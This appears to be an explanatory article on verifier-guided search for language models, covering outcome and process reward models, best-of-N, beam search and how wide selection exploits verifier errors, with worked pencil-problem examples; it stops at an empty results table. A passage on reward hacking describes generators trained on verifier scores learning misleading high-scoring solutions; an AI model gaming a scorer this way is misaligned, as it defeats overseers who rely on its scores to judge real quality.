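# Verifier-guided search at inference time: when a learned verifier helps and when it is exploited

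## How a learned verifier steers a search

Verifier-guided search is a family of methods for getting more accurate answers from a language model after training. One model, the generator, writes several candidate answers, or several continuations of a partial answer. A second model, the verifier, scores each candidate, and a simple rule uses the scores to decide which candidates to keep. This happens at inference time, while the system is answering and the weights of both models stay fixed, so a better answer requires extra computation per question. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, describe the pair as a proposer and a verifier and treat them as two separate places to use that computation.

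The verifier is a neural network, usually a language model adapted to output a number. This score is an estimate and can be wrong. Much of the literature calls the verifier a reward model, because the same network can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The generator is called the policy when it acts in an environment or is being trained.

A small problem shows the parts at work. Mia buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils, gives 15 pencils to her school and shares the rest equally among 3 friends. How many does each friend get? A correct solution takes three steps: 4 × 12 = 48, then 48 − 15 = 33, then 33 ÷ 3 = 11. Suppose that a weak generator reaches 11 in three attempts out of ten. In five it forgets the school and answers 48 ÷ 3 = 16, and the other two end in assorted wrong numbers. (These rates are illustrative, as are all later figures for the pencils.)

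### What the score estimates

An outcome verifier takes a complete solution and estimates the probability that its answer is correct. If the correct answer is 11, a good verifier gives solutions ending in 11 a score near 1 and solutions ending in 16 a score near 0. A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step of a partial solution. Outside question answering, action verifiers score a candidate action in a given situation, such as a robot's movement or a click on a screen.

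The term PRM can refer to a model that estimates whether the latest step is correct, given the steps before it, or to one that estimates how likely the generator is to reach the right answer if it continues from that step. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses "PRM" only for the first kind and calls the second an outcome-supervised value model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for both.

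Suppose the generator opens with "There are 4 boxes, and each holds 12 pencils." That is true, so a step-correctness score should be close to 1. But the sentence leaves the chance of finishing at 11 unchanged at 0.3. Writing 4 × 12 = 48 raises the chance to 0.4. Writing 48 − 15 = 33 then raises it to 0.9, because this generator tends to omit the subtraction.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define the progress of a step as this change: the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it. The restatement scores 0, the multiplication +0.1 and the subtraction +0.5. They argue that a search should use both progress and the forecast. In their illustration, a search that ranks by forecast alone keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05, because it came from a promising start, and discards a step from a poorer start that raised the chance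 by 0.20. Progress also depends on which solver finishes the solution. A very strong solver would reach 11 from either the restatement or the multiplication, so its success rate could not distinguish them. They therefore measure progress with a separate model that is neither too weak nor too strong.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, compared the two estimates in a beam search (described below), using a small open generator with 1.5 billion parameters and five sets of questions in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. A single sampled answer was right 47.9% of the time on average. Beam search on step-correctness scores was right 46.0% of the time, although it generated about 34 times as much text. Beam search on forecasts was right 58.7% of the time, and multiplying the forecast by the step-correctness score lowered accuracy to 53.6%.

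Steps that are correct but unhelpful may explain only part of that gap. The forecasting verifier also had extra training on sampled continuations, which the ready-made step verifier lacked. The step scores improved accuracy on both mathematics sets, for instance from 70.6% to 77.4% on MATH, a collection of competition problems close to the verifier's training data. They lowered accuracy on the other three sets.

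### Where the labels come from

The easiest way to label solutions for an outcome verifier is to compare their final answers with a known answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) used this method to train the first verifier for GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Some of these labels are wrong because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. If the known answer is 11, a solution that reads "12 − 4 + 3 = 11" is labeled "correct" even if those operations make no sense for the problem.

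Step labels take more work to collect. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label each step of solutions written by GPT-4. A "neutral" step is correct, reasonable and easy to check. A "positive" step also moves towards the solution, and any other step is "negative". Mia's restated boxes would be neutral. In an early phase, the solutions grew one approved step at a time, and many got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that "made frustratingly slow progress". The final dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

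Human labels are expensive, and they reflect how one generator writes. Snell and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K to judge solutions from a different model, PaLM 2, and found that even simply selecting solutions by score exploited the PRM's mistakes. They suspected that the PaLM 2 solutions were out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the verifier's training data.

Monte Carlo labels need no human marks on individual steps. To make one, researchers cut a solution off after some step, have the generator complete it several times, and take the share of completions that reach the known answer. For example, if nine of ten completions after the step 48 − 15 = 33 end at the correct answer, 11, the label is 0.9. A verifier trained on these labels learns to forecast whether the generator will succeed, whatever the verifier is called. The labels are also noisy. Fadeeva and colleagues used ten completions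 per partial solution, and with ten, a true chance of 0.3 can easily produce a label anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes a cruder version, which counts a step as correct if the model can reach the right answer from it within a fixed number of tries. Under that rule, the restated boxes would very probably count as correct, and so would a wrong step from which the generator happened to recover.

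The usual training loss for either kind of label is cross-entropy. For a label y between 0 and 1 and a predicted score r, the loss is −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]. Minimizing it pushes r towards a probability.

Preference pairs carry less information per label. A pair consists of two candidates for the same situation and a mark saying which is better. After 4 × 12 = 48, the step "48 − 15 = 33" beats the step "All 48 pencils go to the three friends". A person can supply the mark, or a stronger model, or a comparison of Monte Carlo labels. The standard loss for a pair is the Bradley-Terry loss:

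loss = −log σ(s₊ − s₋), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here s₊ is the score of the preferred candidate and s₋ the score of the rejected one. If the verifier gives the subtraction 2.0 and the faulty step 0.5, the difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the two scores are swapped, σ(−1.5) is about 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70, so training strongly adjusts the verifier to reverse the order. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give a loss of 0.20, because the loss depends only on the difference between scores for candidates in the same situation. A raw score of 2.0 is therefore not a probability, and it can't safely be compared with a 2.0 on another question. This is harmless when a system ranks candidates, but it matters when a system must decide from a score whether to stop.

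### Four procedures

Repeated sampling runs the generator N times on the same question, with some randomness in word choice, and collects N independent, complete answers. It does not use a verifier during generation.

Majority voting returns the most common final answer among the N samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends it where the answer is unique and many lines of reasoning lead to it. It fails on the pencil problem because the generator produces the wrong answer, 16, more often than any other, and failure becomes more likely as N grows.

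Best-of-N scores all N solutions with a verifier and returns the one with the highest score. A single solution ending in 11 is enough for it to return that answer, provided the verifier ranks that solution first. Weighted voting combines this approach with majority voting. It adds up the verifier's scores for all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

Step-level beam search brings the verifier in earlier. In the form that Setlur and colleagues give, with *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) giving nearly the same, it runs as follows:

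1. Sample C candidate first steps, score each, and keep the B best.
2. From each of the B survivors sample C next steps, which makes B × C longer partial solutions.
3. Score these, keep the B best and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until the survivors are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

With B = 2 and C = 3, the pencil problem requires generating 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 steps, as many as five complete solutions. If the scores are good, almost none of those steps go toward finishing solutions that have already left out the school. If they are bad, the search may discard the branch containing 48 − 15 = 33 at the second step, and it cannot recover that branch later. The choice of estimate also matters more for partial solutions, because they don't yet have an answer to judge. As *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out, ordinary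 reward models may not account for where an incomplete path is heading.

### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N with a PRM must combine each solution's step scores into one number. *Adaptive Rectification Sampling for Test-Time Compute Scaling* (2025) lists the minimum, the product and the last score as ways to do this, and the mean is another. These methods can rank the same solutions differently. For example, one solution to the pencil problem might be correct but long-winded, with three restatements among its six steps, while another is short and wrong: "4 × 12 = 48", "All 48 pencils go to the three friends", "48 ÷ 3 = 16".

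| Solution | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, six steps | 0.90 each | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Wrong, three steps | 0.95, 0.60, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

Ranking the solutions by their minimum or mean step score puts the correct one first. Ranking by the last score puts the wrong one first, because its last step, 48 ÷ 3 = 16, is correct and the mistake is one step earlier. Ranking by the product also puts the wrong one first, though narrowly, because each extra step in the correct solution multiplies its score by another number below 1.

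The sensible rule for combining step scores depends on what each score estimates. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given correct steps before it, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues use the product for this reason, though they note that it is slightly biased against long solutions. If each score is a forecast of the final outcome, the last one already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying the forecasts counts the same doubt several times. In practice the choice may matter little. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum, each with neutral steps counted as good or as bad, and all four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of their 500 MATH test problems.

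### Coverage and selection accuracy

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct. Selection accuracy is the share for which the returned answer is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For the pencil problem, with p = 0.3 and N = 8, this is 94%. But the user gets only one answer, and a majority vote over those eight will usually return the wrong one, 16.

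Setlur and colleagues note that the selection accuracy of best-of-N equals coverage when the verifier agrees with the true check. Otherwise, the gap between them is the share of problems for which the system wrote a correct answer but returned a wrong one. A claim that accuracy "rises with more samples" is ambiguous, because adding samples on a fixed set of problems can lower selection accuracy but not coverage. Beam search complicates the comparison because it changes which answers get written. It can reach solutions that the generator rarely samples on its own, but it can also cut off solutions that plain sampling would have found.

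### How verifiers fail

In the simplest failure, the verifier underrates a good candidate and the search discards it. In beam search, this risk grows with the length of the solution. If only one branch is sound and it survives each round of pruning with probability 0.9, it survives three rounds 73% of the time and ten rounds 35% of the time. The verifier can also overrate a bad candidate. Lightman and colleagues give an example in which a solution to a probability problem counts only half the favourable cases and their process reward model misses the mistake.

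Selecting among many candidates can also fail even when the verifier is good on average, because the highest score in a large pool tends to belong to a candidate that the verifier overrates. Suppose one in a hundred wrong solutions to the pencil problem is phrased so that it outscores every correct one. Seven attempts in ten are wrong, so 0.7% of all samples are misleading in this way. A pool of 10 contains at least one about 7% of the time, a pool of 100 about half the time, and a pool of 1,000 almost always. Over the same range, coverage rises from 97% to practically 100%, while best-of-N goes from mostly right to almost always wrong. This is overoptimisation, which means selecting so hard on the score that true quality falls while the score keeps rising.

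There are signs in real data that accuracy can fall as a search widens. Lightman and colleagues found that on the easiest fifth of their problems, the outcome verifier's accuracy dipped slightly as the number of candidates grew, while their process reward model's did not. Fadeeva and colleagues tested a step-scored beam search on 100 science questions, which were far from the mathematical data the verifier was trained on. Accuracy began to fall at a beam width of about three.

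Search leaves the generator unchanged, so a phrasing that occurs in 0.7% of samples keeps occurring at that rate however many samples the system draws. Training the generator on the verifier's score changes these rates. Every misleading solution that earns a high score makes similar solutions more frequent, until the generator produces them regularly. This is usually called reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a flaw in the scorer without doing the task better. Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs, which are often the better choice for selecting among answers, can suffer severely from it in reinforcement learning. A search only samples until it hits a flaw, and the generator doesn't learn the flaw, though papers often say that the search "exploits" the verifier, as Snell and colleagues do of best-of-N.

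An exact checker avoids the selection problem because it doesn't overrate candidates. A proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every inference follows from fixed rules, applies the same rules to the thousandth candidate as to the first, so more candidates can only help. But it needs a formal statement. Simpler rule-based checkers need a reference answer, which exists for training problems but seldom for a user's question, and V and colleagues point out that these checkers can reject "120 minutes" when the reference answer is "2 hours". An exact checker also doesn't check whether the question was translated correctly. A program that checks arithmetic will confirm that 48 ÷ 3 = 16 even though that answer leaves the school 15 pencils short.

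## Choosing among complete answers: early gains and the first reversal

In 2021 language models were still poor at school word problems. A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3, fine-tuned on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, solved about a fifth of the test problems when it wrote out its steps and about a twentieth when it gave only an answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* estimated from the trend across model sizes that fine-tuning alone would need a model of about 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80%, tens of thousands of times the size of the largest GPT-3. The paper instead tried best-of-N with a learned outcome verifier.

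### A hundred attempts per problem

The team first fine-tuned a generator with two passes over the training problems. They then sampled 100 solutions to each problem from the generator, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model for one pass on the marked solutions.

The generator got only two training passes because a verifier needs varied guesses. With more passes, the generator's single best guess kept improving, but its coverage over 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then dropped sharply. The model had become overconfident, and its guesses included fewer ways of solving a problem.

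The verifier was a copy of the generator with one extra output for the score. It produced a score after every token (a word or piece of a word), and during training every token of a solution carried the same label. This is harder than scoring only the finished solution, and the verifier learned more slowly at first than one trained that way, but it ended up more accurate and overfitted less. The team guessed that scoring every token encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorizing the right answer.

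At test time the system ran best-of-N with N = 100. With 6 billion parameters in each model, it slightly beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 answering once. The team described this gain as roughly equal to a 30-fold increase in model size. However, if the computation needed to generate an answer is proportional to the number of parameters, generating 100 answers with the small model takes over three times as much computation as generating one with the large model, before any scoring.

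With few training problems, the verifier gave no benefit, probably because it memorized their answers before it learned anything general about sound reasoning. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The team suspected that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" to distinguish between solutions from the same generator.

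Such heuristics can work well when choosing among 100 candidates and still have exceptions. When the 6-billion-parameter verifier had more solutions to choose from, accuracy rose until about 400 per problem and then began to fall. According to the paper, a wider search is more likely to find "adversarial solutions", wrong ones that the verifier rates highly, and past some point this risk outweighs the benefit of extra candidates. "Adversarial" is a strong word here, since the generator sampled at random and had no information about the verifier's weaknesses.

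Voting among the top-ranked solutions helped. With 100 samples, it worked best to let the top three to five vote on the final answer, and with 3,200 samples, about the top 30. A single solution with a mistakenly high score can rank first, but it is unlikely to win a vote among 30.

### The arithmetic of a reversal

The pencil problem showed how a rare wrong answer with too high a score can end up being selected from a large pool. With a simpler invented question, we can calculate accuracy at every pool size and find the best one. Each sampled answer is right with probability 0.2. With probability 0.001, it is wrong but outscores every right answer. All other wrong answers score below the right ones.

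Best-of-N returns a right answer when the pool contains at least one right answer and no misleading one. The chance of a pool without misleading answers is 0.999^N. Some of those pools hold nothing but ordinary wrong answers, which happens with probability 0.799^N, so

chance of returning a right answer = 0.999^N − 0.799^N

The first row of the table gives the result. The other rows change one number at a time.

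| Invented question | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 24 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | Best N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 20% of the time, misleading 0.1% | 20% | 88% | 97% | 90% | 37% | 24 |
| Misleading answers ten times rarer | 20% | 89% | 99% | 99% | 90% | about 35 |
| Easy: right 80% of the time | 80% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 37% | 5 |
| Hard: right 1% of the time | 1% | 9% | 21% | 57% | 37% | about 239 |

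Making the misleading answers ten times rarer moves the peak only from 24 to about 35 samples, but it makes the fall after the peak much gentler. The difficulty of the question moves the peak much more. On an easy question, there is almost nothing to gain after five samples, so each additional sample mostly adds another chance of a misleading answer. On a hard question, continuing to sample for a right answer is worth that risk for much longer.

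Benchmark accuracy is an average of many such curves. If this model is roughly right, accuracy on GSM8K peaks at 400 sampled answers because losses on the easier problems then begin to outweigh gains on the harder ones, and accuracy on many individual problems would have started to fall well before that.

### A verifier that kept improving

Two years later Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem from a GPT-4 generator and found no such reversal for their process reward model. It beat both majority voting and an outcome verifier at every number of samples N, and its lead grew with N. On one hand-picked trigonometry problem, only about one attempt in a thousand succeeded, but the process reward model ranked a correct solution first.

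Any of several changes since 2021 could postpone a reversal. The models were much stronger, the MATH problems were harder than school word problems, the labels marked individual steps, and the researchers had changed which solutions they labelled.

That last change targeted the misleading answers. For about 95% of the labels, the researchers sampled many solutions, ranked them with the current process reward model, and sent human labellers the highest-scoring ones whose final answers were wrong. They then retrained the model on the new labels, and repeated this process for ten rounds. The labelled solutions were therefore the ones that best-of-N would have returned by mistake. In the invented question, this would mean finding the 0.1% of misleading answers in each round and adding them to the training data.

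The outcome verifier from the same project helps separate these causes. It followed the 2021 recipe, with 100 ordinary samples per problem and labels from final answers, but it was built on GPT-4. Lightman and colleagues report only one fall for it, a slight dip on the easiest fifth of the problems, where we would expect the earliest peak based on the table above. So stronger models or harder problems, rather than step labels, probably account for part of the difference from 2021.

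Step labels also seem to matter. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained verifiers on identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Verifiers trained on step labels chose better among 500 candidates at every size of training set. Outcome labels from the large model also worked better than labels from checking final answers, presumably because a final-answer check accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Focusing step labelling on convincing solutions with wrong answers made it about 2.6 times as data-efficient. Because the large model supplied all the step labels, the small models could have learned to miss the same errors it does.

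A reversal could still occur beyond 1,860 samples. When answers that mislead the verifier are very rare, performance looks almost flat in that range, as it does at 100 samples in the second row of the table.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Overoptimisation is hard to study with human judges because tracing a whole curve takes an enormous number of judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to compare pairs of answers to open-ended instructions, then trained smaller verifiers, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the resulting preferences. They could then select answers by a small verifier's score and use the large model to find the "true" scores of those answers.

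They measured the strength of selection by how far best-of-N shifts the distribution of returned answers away from the generator's own. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: for each returned answer, take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, and average. For best-of-N it has a simple formula:

divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula comes from ranking all possible answers by the verifier's score. Let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. For a single random sample, u is uniform, and for the best of N samples it has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) over best-of-N samples, which equals log N plus N − 1 times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. If some answers tie, the formula gives an upper bound.

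With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 1.4 at N = 10, 3.6 at 100, 5.9 at 1,000 and 10 at 60,000. Each tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3. The formula doesn't include the verifier's quality, so the same divergence can accompany a large improvement or a large loss.

Gao and colleagues found that the true score followed a simple curve. With d for the square root of the divergence, and the generator's average score set to zero,

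true score = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α describes how quickly selection improves results at first, and β how strongly it harms them later. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at about 147 samples and the return to zero at about 24 million. Because d grows slowly with N, results can decline over a very wide range of sample counts before selection becomes worse than no selection.

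The researchers chose this form after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger verifiers had smaller values of β. More training pairs also helped, although verifiers trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, but the larger one had less to gain.

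Random error in the scores would not produce this curve. Suppose the verifier's score is true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves. If quality and noise vary equally, an answer scoring 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point above average in true quality. Half of the apparent gain from selection is then noise, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. For true quality to fall, the link between score and quality has to weaken or reverse at high scores. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to this, as selection reaches answers unlike the verifier's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a verifier may keep giving them higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

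Scores on individual questions change much less smoothly than the average. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the verifier chose "A sponge". From 100 to 1,000 samples, it chose an answer about a tornado full of debris, which it scored much higher than the sponge but the reference model scored much lower. At 30,000, it chose a description of potholes, which the reference model rated above the sponge. The reference model stands in for human judgment, so the experiment doesn't capture any errors that model makes about what people want.

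### When a peak is inevitable, and when there is none

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that the rise and fall must also appear elsewhere, which a fitted curve doesn't explain. They define the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which stronger selection lowers true quality while the verifier's score keeps rising. For best-of-N, the threshold is a number of samples, which is 24 in the invented question.

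Their argument uses the same ranking from 0 to 1, with r(u) as the average true quality of answers at position u. The expected quality of the returned answer is the average of r(u), weighted by N·u^(N−1). The theorem requires that true quality stays within fixed limits and that raising N shifts weight steadily towards higher scores, as it does in best-of-N when there are no ties. Under these conditions, expected quality either moves in one direction as N grows or has exactly one turning point.

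In their account, which of these happens depends on the two ends of the ranking. If r(u) rises at the bottom and falls at the top, accuracy rises and then falls. If r(u) rises at both ends, more samples keep improving accuracy. If it falls at both, selection lowers accuracy from the start. If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, accuracy drops early and then recovers.

The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose answers are right if they lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the verifier's ranking or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. Quality is bounded, as the theorem requires. Yet best-of-N is right 61% of the time at N = 3, 5% at N = 45 and 63% at N = 1,000, so its accuracy changes direction twice. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with N.

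If true quality rises to a single peak along the verifier's ranking and then falls, the quality of best-of-N also has at most one peak as N grows. The invented question fits this pattern, with ordinary wrong answers at the bottom, right answers above them and the misleading 0.1% at the top. If average quality never falls as the verifier's score rises, there is no reversal at any N. This condition can hold for a noisy verifier and fail for an otherwise excellent one.

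When a verifier selects one answer from many, its accuracy on the answers it scores highest matters far more than its accuracy on ordinary samples. With 1,000 candidates, the returned answer typically scores in about the top 0.1% of what the generator would produce. A test on a few hundred random answers may include none that score this high. Any rule that keeps sampling until a score is high enough also depends on the verifier's accuracy among high-scoring answers.

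Khalaf and colleagues use their analysis to build a tuning method that takes a set of answers with both verifier scores and true scores, estimates r(u), and solves for the N at which expected quality stops rising. They also tune a softer rule that picks a candidate at random but favours high scores, adjusting how strongly it favours them. They tested both with a 1.4-billion-parameter generator and 44-million-parameter verifiers, using 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning found the peak wherever one existed. In some runs the verifier's scores conflicted with true quality from the beginning, and the best choice was not to use the verifier.

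The method needs true scores for calibration, including enough near the top of the ranking to predict when performance will decline. Using a single N for a whole benchmark is also a compromise, because performance on easy questions peaks at a much smaller N.

### Harm on easy questions

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, tested whether difficulty matters in this way with newer open models. They sorted 500 MATH problems into five levels by how often the generator solved each one in ten tries, then compared best-of-N with majority voting, using 32 samples per problem. Best-of-N did worse than majority voting on the easiest problems and better on the hardest. The pattern also held on GSM8K and a set of olympiad problems.

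When a generator is right eight times in ten, a majority vote over 32 answers is almost always right. A verifier can't improve on that by much, but it can select one bad solution over the majority answer. When the generator is usually wrong, the majority is often wrong too, and only a verifier can pick out a correct answer that is in the minority.

The exam results from Lightman and colleagues show a similar split. Majority voting solved between 72% and 82% of fresh questions from university-level calculus, chemistry and physics exams for school students, and the outcome verifier did worse on all three. On a harder mathematics competition, the outcome verifier solved 49% and majority voting 33%. The process reward model beat majority voting on all four sets. Each set had only 45 to 84 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

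Choosing answers with an outcome verifier can give much lower overall accuracy than majority voting. On MATH with the open model Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues report 38% accuracy for a single answer, 57% for majority voting, 47% for best-of-N with an outcome verifier and 62% for best-of-N with a process reward model. Comparing the outcome verifier only with a single answer would show a nine-point gain and hide the fact that majority voting gains nineteen points.

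They also counted how often a larger pool replaced a right choice with a wrong one. These switches became more common as samples were added, and verifier selection produced more of them than voting. The count alone doesn't show a net loss, since a larger pool also replaces wrong choices with right ones. But coverage kept rising after accuracy levelled off, so the verifiers were missing many of the right answers in the pool.

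For most questions, the highest-scoring wrong solution had a final answer that appeared fewer than five times in the whole sample. Li and colleagues suggest that verifiers trained on pairs of typical solutions have never learned to judge such rare ones. That would fit the out-of-distribution explanation, but the result needs a baseline, because if a generator scatters its mistakes over dozens of answers, a verifier that scored at random would often rank a rare one highest too. Their experiment with sampling temperature, which controls how random the generator's word choice is, gives the explanation separate support. Raising the temperature lowered best-of-N accuracy throughout, although coverage and majority voting stayed steady until the temperature was quite high.

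Their remedy builds on weighted voting, under which a rare answer usually needs more than one mistakenly high score to win. With Llama 3.1 on MATH, weighted voting alone raised the outcome verifier's result from 47% to 53%, still below the plain vote, and left the process reward model's result at 62%. Their full method also stops early when the samples agree and starts new attempts from the opening steps of promising solutions. It reached 67% with the process reward model but only 49% with the outcome verifier.

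### Marking down unfamiliar answers

Reducing N limits the damage but also loses correct answers that appear only in a large pool. Another approach is to keep the large pool and put less trust in high scores on unusual candidates. Reinforcement learning researchers call this pessimism, which means acting on a low value within the plausible range when an estimate is uncertain.

Huang and colleagues applied the idea to best-of-N in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). As *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes it, the 2025 method uses rejection sampling to limit how far the distribution of returned answers may drift from the generator's own. It has strong theoretical guarantees, including that more samples do not make results worse. Yu, Wu and Block object that it is too conservative in practice, because it restrains every unusual answer equally, including those that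 are unusual because they are good. They propose a competing method, so their criticism should be treated with some care.

Their own method, caution, gives each candidate a separate penalty. While a verifier reads an answer, its middle layers produce a long list of numbers that represent the text. Yu and his co-authors train a small second network to predict those numbers, using ordinary answers from the generator. The prediction is good for answers like the ones in training and poor for strange ones, so the size of the error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The system then ranks candidates by

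adjusted score = verifier's score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training needs prompts but no labels for right and wrong answers.

Three hypothetical candidates illustrate the penalty's possible effects. The first is a strange wrong answer with an inflated score, the second is correct but uses an uncommon method, and the third makes a common kind of mistake.

| Candidate | Verifier's score | Prediction error | Adjusted, λ = 1 | Adjusted, λ = 2 |
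|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and strange | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 | −1.8 |
| Right but uncommon | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Wrong and ordinary | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Without a penalty, the strange answer scores highest. With a moderate penalty, the right answer scores highest, but a heavier one puts the familiar mistake ahead of it. This last error comes from too much pessimism and should be worst on hard questions, where right answers are themselves rare.

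Yu and colleagues tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter generator and an OpenAssistant reward model. They trained the error predictor only on GSM8K, then used it on GSM8K, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks outside school mathematics. Each cell in the table below gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Ranking by | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
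|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Score with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy by about three points and removed most of the later decline, but accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak.

The method in the last row ignores the verifier's score and returns the most familiar-looking answer. Surprisingly, it came within about a point of the combined ranking on GSM8K and was the best of the three on the other two sets. This verifier evidently contributed little there beyond its internal representation of the text. Choosing the most typical answer somewhat resembles majority voting, which may explain part of the gain from caution. The penalty could do more harm with a stronger verifier, but these results don't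 show how much.

Another GSM8K experiment varied the weight of the penalty relative to the score at N = 512. Accuracy rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% when the penalty had 80% of the weight, then fell to 79.8% when it had all of it. Too heavy a penalty did little harm here, where most right answers look ordinary. It did more harm with a cruder measure of unfamiliarity, in which the second network learned to predict the output of a random network instead of the verifier's own representation. With that measure, increasing the penalty steadily lowered the best accuracy at any N, from 78.9% to 77.0%.

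Best-of-N can also work under a safety constraint. The system discards every candidate that a separate safety verifier rejects, then returns the highest-scoring one that remains. The safety verifier can also be wrong, so a larger pool creates more chances for an unsafe answer to pass the filter and score highest.

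## Step verifiers trained on preferences between possible next steps

Human step labels are expensive, and Monte Carlo labels are noisy. Two research groups, in 2024 and 2025, used Monte Carlo estimates only to decide which of two possible next steps is better. They then trained the verifier on the resulting preference pairs instead of training it to reproduce each estimate as a score.

### Three candidates for one step

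Suppose the generator has written 4 × 12 = 48 for the pencil problem and proposes three ways to continue. We sample eight completions from each candidate and count how many reach the correct answer, 11.

| Candidate next step | Correct completions |
|---|---|
| Subtraction: "48 − 15 = 33" | 7 of 8 |
| Reminder: "The school's 15 pencils come off first" | 6 of 8 |
| Mistake: "All 48 pencils go to the three friends" | 1 of 8 |

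These candidates are siblings, meaning they continue the same partial solution. They form three pairs, and we can calculate how much to trust each pair. The last column assumes that every true success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely before we saw the completions.

| Pair | Gap in success rate | Chance that the order is right |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction over reminder | 0.125 | 71% |
| Reminder over mistake | 0.625 | 99.2% |
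| Subtraction over mistake | 0.75 | 99.8% |

Only the two pairs that include the mistake are reliable, because two equally good steps, each with a true success rate of 13 in 16, would still produce unequal counts about three times in four.

The pairs also omit how often each candidate succeeds. If the counts had been 3, 3 and 0, dropping the tie would leave the same two pairs, but even the best candidates would fail more often than they succeed. A verifier trained only on these pairs can't distinguish the two cases.

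### Growing a tree to collect pairs

He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*, built a verifier called Tree-PLV from pairs of this kind. They collect the pairs by growing a tree of partial solutions for each training question:

1. The generator proposes several first steps.
2. Each step gets a Monte Carlo label, which becomes its value.
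3. The search picks the step with the highest value and samples several next steps from it, which it values in the same way.
4. This continues until a solution is complete. Siblings whose values differ by at least 0.375 become pairs.

With eight completions per step, that margin is three completions. It would discard the pair of subtraction and reminder and keep the other two.

He and colleagues then extend both halves of each pair to full solutions. The better step gets a completion that ends correctly and the worse step one that ends incorrectly. With r for the verifier's score, the loss adds up one Bradley-Terry term for every step from the point where the two solutions split:

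loss = −Σ log σ(r(better solution up to step i) − r(worse solution up to step i))

After the split, the terms compare steps that no longer share a prefix. This trains the verifier to compare whole solutions to the same question. Although Tree-PLV was trained on steps, the team tested it only on choosing among whole solutions (best-of-N), with 64 solutions per mathematics problem and 10 per common-sense question.

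The main baselines were an outcome verifier and Math-Shepherd, a process reward model that is also trained on automatic completions but uses correct/incorrect labels. The accuracies below are with Mistral-7B as the generator.

| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
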